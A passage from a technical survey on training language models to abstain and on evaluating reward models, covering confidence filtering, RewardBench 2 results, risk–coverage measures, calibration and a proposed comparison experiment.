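This doesn't fully explain the TruthRL results. Those policies ended up with coverage between 19% and 92% instead of refusing everything. On TriviaQA, the original Qwen model got more than 56% of the questions right, so answering everything would have earned a positive average reward when abstaining earned zero.

The opposite problem can arise when the policy never abstains. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) deduct a fixed penalty from every answer and nothing from an abstention. If all sampled replies are answers, subtracting the group average cancels the penalty, and the policy gets no signal to abstain.

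In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) vary how strongly they encourage abstention on each question according to how often the policy's attempts at it succeed. After the normalisation, they add $1-2\hat p$ to each abstention's value, where $\hat p$ is the share of correct attempts in the group. This term is positive when $\hat p$ is below 50% and negative when it is above, so it strengthens the existing 50% rule without making it adjustable. In a single training run, the method handled abstention better than a fixed reward on 17 of 31 test sets, which is close to what chance would give.

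### Training the policy to abstain or filtering its answers

Che and colleagues recommend keeping the decision to abstain out of training. Their policy always answers and reports a confidence $c$. Besides a reward for being correct, it earns $1-(Y-c)^2$, where $Y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This second reward is highest on average when $c$ equals the true chance of being right. The developer applies a confidence cut-off only when the system is in use, and can change the cut-off without retraining.

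Such a confidence report still has to be comparable across questions. In experiments on mathematics, *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the squared-error reward alone did not achieve this. Leaving out an additional reward, calculated across many questions, for ranking right answers above wrong ones hurt results most. Thirty-two replies to one question were too few to give a stable cut-off.

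Zhang and colleagues compared training a policy to abstain with filtering its answers afterwards. For the filtering, they trained each policy only to answer correctly, then withheld its least confident answers until as many remained as the abstaining policy gave. One of their confidence measures was a *probe*, a weighted sum of the policy's internal state that predicts whether an answer is correct. A probe has the same form as the final layer of a reward model, but it is trained on right-or-wrong labels, so a score of zero means the same thing for every question.

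The table shows the error rate on answered questions, averaged over three models and three datasets. Each row has the same coverage as the policy trained to abstain.

| Method of training to abstain | Policy trained to abstain | Original policy with probe | Accuracy-trained policy with probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL, abstention reward 0 | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
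| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

TruthRL did better than filtering the original policy's answers, but mainly because its training had also improved the answers. The original policy had got about 84% of the questions TruthRL declined wrong. For a filter based on how much repeated answers differed in meaning, the figure was 85%. When the filtered policy was also trained for accuracy, it had a lower error rate than TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons. Its average advantage of 1.5 points came entirely from Qwen3-8B, the only reasoning model, and it did slightly worse than TruthRL on the other two models. On this evidence, the main reason to prefer filtering is that the developer can adjust it after training.

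Terven and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with Qwen3-14B. They used 8,000 labelled answers to train a copy of the model to predict whether a proposed answer was correct, then calibrated its predictions on another 500 questions. Using this selector to decide when to answer, instead of the original model's calibrated confidence, raised coverage on TriviaQA from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the error rate from 23.0% to 14.5%. Four ways of training the policy to abstain with reinforcement learning had error rates between 22% and 31%, and the differences among them were inconclusive. The selector and the policies had different training budgets, so the comparison doesn't show that reinforcement learning is worse in general.

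The selector's cut-offs did not carry over to another set of questions. If its probabilities were accurate, sending only answers that it gave more than an 85% chance of being right would keep the error rate below 15%. At this cut-off, the error rate was 11% on TriviaQA but 34% on NQ-Open. Under a score whose penalty for mistakes matched this cut-off, the selector did slightly worse on NQ-Open than a system that never answered. A partial human review found that some of the answers marked wrong were correct but worded differently, but crediting them still didn't bring the score above zero.

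The calibration consists of only two numbers, a scale and a shift, which the researchers fitted on TriviaQA. Refitting them on NQ-Open would probably bring the average error rate closer to the target, but it could not improve the selector's ranking of the answers, which was also worse on NQ-Open.

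## Measuring reward models that rank and abstain

A reward model that ranks replies well may still be useless for deciding when to withhold a reply, so developers need to test the two abilities separately. The tests for ranking are better established.

### Pairwise accuracy and its ceiling

Pairwise accuracy is the share of held-out comparisons in which the reward model gives the higher score to the reply the rater chose. Random scores get 50%. Pairwise accuracy depends only on the order of the two scores, so it does not show whether the gaps between scores are too wide or the zero point is in the wrong place.

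Disagreement between raters limits a reward model's measured accuracy. If 70% of raters prefer reply A, a model that always puts A first matches a single rater's label only 70% of the time. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual ceiling on agreement between people at 70% to 80%. A reward model's best possible accuracy can be higher than the rate at which raters agree, and the two are equal only in one extreme case, when raters are either unanimous or evenly split on every pair. If half the pairs are unanimous and the other half are coin flips, two raters agree 75% of the time and the best possible accuracy is also 75%. But if every pair splits raters about 85 to 15, two raters still agree about 75% of the time, while the best possible accuracy is 85%. A developer needs several labels per pair to estimate this limit. The limit is lower when raters pick from four replies, since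 agreement involving OpenAI's hired raters in 2019 was only 38% to 46%.

A single score also cannot satisfy two users with opposite tastes. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests models on individual preferences, and the best model, Gemini-3-Flash, scored below 76% in all three subject areas.

### RewardBench 2

Best-of-four accuracy is stricter than pairwise accuracy because the model has to score one right reply above three wrong ones. Random scores succeed 25% of the time. If the errors in the scores behave like Gumbel noise and each wrong reply is equally likely to outscore the right one, a model that is correct on 80% of pairs is correct on 57% of sets of four.

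*RewardBench 2* uses this format for five of its six domains. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are previously unreleased queries from real users, so a reward model is less likely to have trained on them.

| Domain | Prompts | What makes a reply right or wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Factuality | 475 | Wrong replies contain factual errors, some of them made on instruction |
| Precise instructions | 160 | A program checks a constraint such as "Answer without the letter u" |
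| Mathematics | 183 | A majority vote among sampled answers, then a manual check |
| Safety | 450 | Written criteria for when to refuse, then a manual check |
| Focus | 495 | Wrong replies answer a slightly different prompt |
| Ties | 102 | Each question has several right answers |

Some of these choices rule out other explanations for a high score. In the instruction domain, all four replies to a prompt come from the same language model, so the reward model doesn't have to compare a well-written reply that breaks the constraint with a poor one that obeys it. The full benchmark uses replies from 20 models, because the researchers found that reward models slightly favour text from the model they were built on. For factuality, they kept an item only if two AI judges agreed on it, which removed about 30% of the items.

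The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, so one Ties prompt counts nearly five times as much as one Focus prompt.

### Questions with several right answers

The Ties domain has questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven right answers. The score combines two tests. In the first, every right answer must score above every wrong one. In the other, the gap between right and wrong answers must be larger than the spread among the right ones:

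$$\min_{\text{right}} r - \max_{\text{wrong}} r \;>\; \max_{\text{right}} r - \min_{\text{right}} r.$$

Here are three imaginary reward models, with three right answers and two wrong ones.

| Answer | Model X | Model Y | Model Z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red | 3.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| Green | 2.6 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| Blue | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| Pink (wrong) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Brown (wrong) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
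| Gap, lowest right to highest wrong | 1.5 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| Spread among right answers | 0.6 | 3.5 | 2.3 |

Model X passes both tests. Model Y puts the answers in an acceptable order but fails the gap test, and Model Z fails both because it scores "pink" above "blue". A test with "red" as the only right answer would give all three the same result. In reinforcement learning, a policy trained on Model Y would gain 0.6 by correcting "pink" to "blue" and 3.5 by switching from "blue" to "red", so it would probably learn to say "red" every time.

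Adding a constant to all the scores, or doubling them, changes neither result. The Ties score therefore doesn't measure the zero point, and a model can do well on it even if its predicted probability of a tie is very inaccurate.

Random scores almost never pass. With seven right and seven wrong answers, they would rank all the right ones above all the wrong ones once in 3,432 attempts on average. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) reports Ties scores of only 5.5 and 6.1 out of 100 for ordinary reward models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters.

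Larger models can handle ties well without a special loss for them. *RewardBench 2* trained reward models from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model using ordinary Bradley–Terry pairs. They scored 62.4 on Ties when trained on one preference dataset, 56.0 on another and 87.6 on both. Each figure comes from the best of several training runs, so how much combining the datasets helps is uncertain, but the gain suggests that varied pairs can teach a model to give equally good answers similar scores.

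### Leading results

| Domain | Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | LMUnit, 72B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Factuality | 84.6 | 87.2 | 75.5 | 82.7 |
| Instructions | 66.3 | 54.4 | 61.9 | 41.9 |
| Maths | 77.6 | 72.7 | 89.8 | 74.9 |
| Safety | 96.7 | 91.3 | 88.1 | 89.5 |
| Focus | 98.4 | 96.8 | 80.5 | 86.2 |
| Ties | 81.2 | 90.1 | 81.1 | 83.7 |
| Average | 84.1 | 82.1 | 79.5 | 76.5 |

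The top model is a fairly small scalar reward model. The other three are generative judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 date from 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of how well current chatbots judge. In June 2026, *Skill-RM* (2026) still listed Skywork's 84.1 as the second-highest result in its comparison, ahead of the paper's own judge at 82.9.

The average score hides large differences between categories. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) reports that a judge using learned rubrics scored 81.9 on precise instructions, compared with the 64.1 it measured for Skywork. On safety, the judge scored 72.4 and Skywork scored 96.7.

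Some published averages also leave out or change the Ties domain, so they aren't comparable with the ones in the table. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) drops the domain, leaving 1,763 prompts, and *VERA* (2026) has its judges pick a single answer instead of measuring gaps.

### Whether a high score predicts a useful reward model

A reward model's score on RewardBench 2 largely predicts how well it performs in best-of-N sampling. *RewardBench 2* tested this by having 113 reward models choose among 16 replies to each prompt from seven other benchmarks. The correlation between a model's score and the quality of its choices was 0.87. Scores in the Ties and Focus domains were weaker predictors, perhaps because none of the seven benchmarks tests those skills directly. The paper used a fairly weak policy to write the replies because stronger ones got so many right that the choice hardly mattered.

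The results differ for reinforcement learning, where the researchers trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy with 17 reward models. Before training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks, and DPO on similar preference data raised that average to 60.3.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-N result | After reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nine decent ones, matched to the policy | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
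| Three poor ones, matched to the policy | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Two trained on different prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three built on a different base model | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The three models in the bottom row were the best of the 17 for best-of-N, yet the policies trained with them barely improved. Among the nine decent matched models, the correlation between the benchmark score and the trained policy's result is about −0.25, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models. The benchmark can rule out a bad reward model for reinforcement learning, but it helps little in choosing among decent ones. Reporting the best checkpoint from several training settings may have narrowed the differences between the decent models' results.

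Zhou and colleagues looked for a similar link with a benchmark published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. It has pairs and lists of replies, and a model gets a list right only if it scores the winner above every loser. The 19 models they tested scored about 17.5 points lower on lists than on pairs. GPT-4 supplied the labels by grading each reply. On a sample of 200 pairs, human raters, who could not declare a tie, agreed with GPT-4 on helpfulness about 75% of the time.

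The study then ranked the reward models by how well each chose among five replies on other benchmarks. Rankings from lists generally matched these results better than rankings from pairs did, and the original RewardBench matched them poorly. Giving more weight to pairs on which AI judges agreed did not improve the match. The results support using lists to test reward models for best-of-N selection, but the study did not include reinforcement learning.

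The highest-ranked scalar model in that study, Starling-RM-34B, was trained on rankings of several replies. It was also the largest scalar model tested, so its success is weak evidence that ranking losses help.

LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* adds that the right measure depends on how the reward model is used. Accuracy may suit tasks that compare individual replies, such as training, while a correlation between rankings may suit tasks that compare whole language models.

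### Coverage and risk on ten prompts

None of these scores shows whether a system withholds the answers it should. Researchers usually measure this with *coverage*, the share of prompts the system answers, and *selective risk*, the error rate among those answers. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) defines both for systems that check scientific claims.

Suppose a system has chosen its best reply to each of ten prompts, and people have judged whether each reply is acceptable. The table lists the replies by score. For each row, the last two columns give the coverage and risk if the system sends only that reply and those above it.

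| Score | Acceptable? | Coverage | Selective risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.4 | Yes | 10% | 0% |
| 1.9 | Yes | 20% | 0% |
| 1.5 | Yes | 30% | 0% |
| 1.1 | No | 40% | 25% |
| 0.8 | Yes | 50% | 20% |
| 0.4 | Yes | 60% | 17% |
| 0.2 | No | 70% | 29% |
| −0.3 | Yes | 80% | 25% |
| −0.9 | No | 90% | 33% |
| −1.6 | No | 100% | 40% |

With a cut-off at zero, the system sends seven replies, two of them unacceptable. Coverage is 70% and selective risk is 2/7, or 29%. *Precision*, the share of sent replies that are acceptable, is 5/7, or 71%. The *false positive rate*, the share of unacceptable replies that the system sends, is 2/4, or 50%. *Recall*, the share of acceptable replies that it sends, is 5/6, or 83%.

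Unlike the false positive rate, precision depends on how hard the prompts are. If the test had twice as many bad replies with the same distribution of scores, the false positive rate would still be 50%, but precision would fall to 5/9, or 56%.

The same change can look large or small depending on the measure. When Rho and Lee raised their cut-off, false acceptances fell from 210 to 63 and the false positive rate fell from 54.1% to 15.8%, but precision rose only from 88.0% to 94.3%. Selective risk fell by about half, less than the 70% drop in false acceptances, because the system also sent far fewer replies.

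The *area under the risk–coverage curve* summarises performance across all cut-offs. The curve plots selective risk against coverage, with straight lines joining the points, and a smaller area is better. For the ten prompts, the area is 0.17. A perfect ordering of the same replies would give 0.09, and random ordering would give 0.36 on average.

The area under the curve depends on both the replies and the scores, so a policy that writes better replies lowers it even if the scores are random. It also gives weight to very low coverage, which few products would accept. Results from Abdaljalil and colleagues show why the whole curve matters. They conclude that withholding uncertain answers substantially reduces risk, but on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, withholding the least confident 20% of answers slightly raised the error rate of the rest for all six language models they tested.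 With GPT-4o mini, for example, it rose from 51.5% to 56.0%.

On their other dataset, SciFact, a stripped-down system that defaulted to a non-committal answer scored 100%. This implies that every test claim had the same label, so results on SciFact cannot settle the question.

### Turning choices into accept and reject labels

Computing precision or a false positive rate requires knowing which replies are acceptable. Raters who either pick one reply or reject them all don't directly label each reply as acceptable or not, so Rho and Lee propose converting their choices into labels. If the rater picks a reply, it counts as acceptable and the others get no label. If the rater rejects the whole set, every reply in it counts as unacceptable.

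Leaving the losers unlabelled is fair to the raters, who may have found a losing reply perfectly acceptable. In the outside-option model, the labels a reply does get are also correct on average, since

$$\frac{P(i)}{P(i)+P(\text{reject all})} = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+1} = \sigma(r_i),$$

which is the share of raters who would accept the reply on its own. But good replies get labels more often than bad ones. Of the four replies about the blue sky, the best gets a label in 55% of sets and the worst in 20%.

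This can make a reward model look much better than it is. For example, raters might see 100 sets of four replies. In 80 sets, only one reply is acceptable, and raters pick it. In the other 20, all four are bad, and raters reject them all. A reward model that can identify which prompts the policy handles badly, but cannot tell one reply from another, would score every reply in the 80 sets above zero and every reply in the 20 sets below zero.

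| | Converted labels | Every reply judged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acceptable replies | 80 | 80 |
| Unacceptable replies | 80 | 320 |
| Precision | 100% | 25% |
| False positive rate | 0% | 75% |

The test leaves out the 240 bad replies that lost to a good one, even though best-of-N might send one of these by mistake. Best-of-four accuracy would expose the problem, because the model would pick the right reply in only about 25% of the 80 sets. A more direct remedy is to have raters judge at least a sample of the losing replies one at a time. Rho and Lee's experiment on film reviews could avoid the problem because a sentiment classifier gave every reply a true score, but a test with human raters would have no such score.

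### Calibration of choices, ties and rejections

A model is *calibrated* if, for example, events to which it gives a probability of 70% happen 70% of the time. Calibration is separate from ranking, and Terven and colleagues measured both for Qwen3-14B's confidence scores on trivia questions. Rescaling the scores with two fitted numbers cut the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, from 0.314 to 0.189 (lower is better). The rescaling kept the answers in the same order, so the chance that a correct answer scored higher than a wrong one stayed at 77.9%. Their trained selector raised that chance to 85.2%.

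The same kind of rescaling works for a reward model with an outside option. A tester replaces each score $r$ with $\alpha r + \beta$ and fits $\alpha$ and $\beta$ on held-out comparisons. When a rater picks a reply, the odds between the candidates depend only on $\alpha$, because $\beta$ cancels, but the rejection rate depends on both. If the model also predicts ties, the tester needs to fit its tie parameter $\theta$ too. The tester should check predictions of choices, rejections and ties separately, since a model can be right about choices and badly wrong about rejections.

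For example, the outside-option model predicts that raters will reject all four sky replies 15% of the time. If they actually reject such sets 30% of the time, and their choices among the replies are as predicted, $\beta$ is −0.90. Adding $\beta$ to every score lowers the best reply's score from 1 to 0.10, which is barely acceptable, and the next one's from 0.5 to −0.40. The order of the replies stays the same, so a test of ranking would not have detected the error.

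A reward model can be perfectly calibrated overall and still be useless if it predicts the average rejection rate for every set. Comparing the reward model's loss on held-out labels with the loss from constant predictions shows whether it has learned more than the average. Checking calibration separately for each type of prompt and each number of candidates also helps, because the outside-option formula predicts too few rejections when a set contains many near-copies.

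### The experiment that would isolate the abstention term

To find out what an outside option adds, a researcher could train several reward models from the same base model, using one set of human comparisons that includes rejections. The first model would be trained without the rejections, using the ordinary softmax loss. The second would be trained with the outside option in every comparison. If the second model were better at withholding answers, the reason might be only that it had seen more labels.

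A useful control would therefore be a model trained without the rejections, which are then used only to fit $\alpha$ and $\beta$. This model would have seen the same labels, but it could only move the zero point by the same amount for every prompt. If the outside option beat this control, the advantage would come from learning how raters' standards vary with the prompt, which is the main argument for the outside option. Terven and colleagues ran this kind of control for their selector. They fit a simple rescaling of the original score to the same 8,000 training labels, and it did not reproduce the selector's gain.

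The test would need new prompts on which people judge every reply separately. The researcher would compare the versions' selective risk at equal coverage and their best-of-N accuracy to see whether learning to reject makes the ranking worse. Training each version several times would show how much of the difference is due to chance.

No published study appears to have compared reward models trained with and without an option to abstain. Rho and Lee trained their reward model only with the outside option, and Sparrow's ablations did not test its phantom option. Abdaljalil and colleagues compared their claim-checking pipeline with and without abstention, but they did so by removing a confidence cut-off, not by changing how a reward model learns.

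The experiment would not have to be very large. An 80% chance of detecting a fall in selective risk from 20% to 15% at 70% coverage requires about 1,300 test prompts if each model has its own prompts, and probably fewer if all the models answer the same ones.
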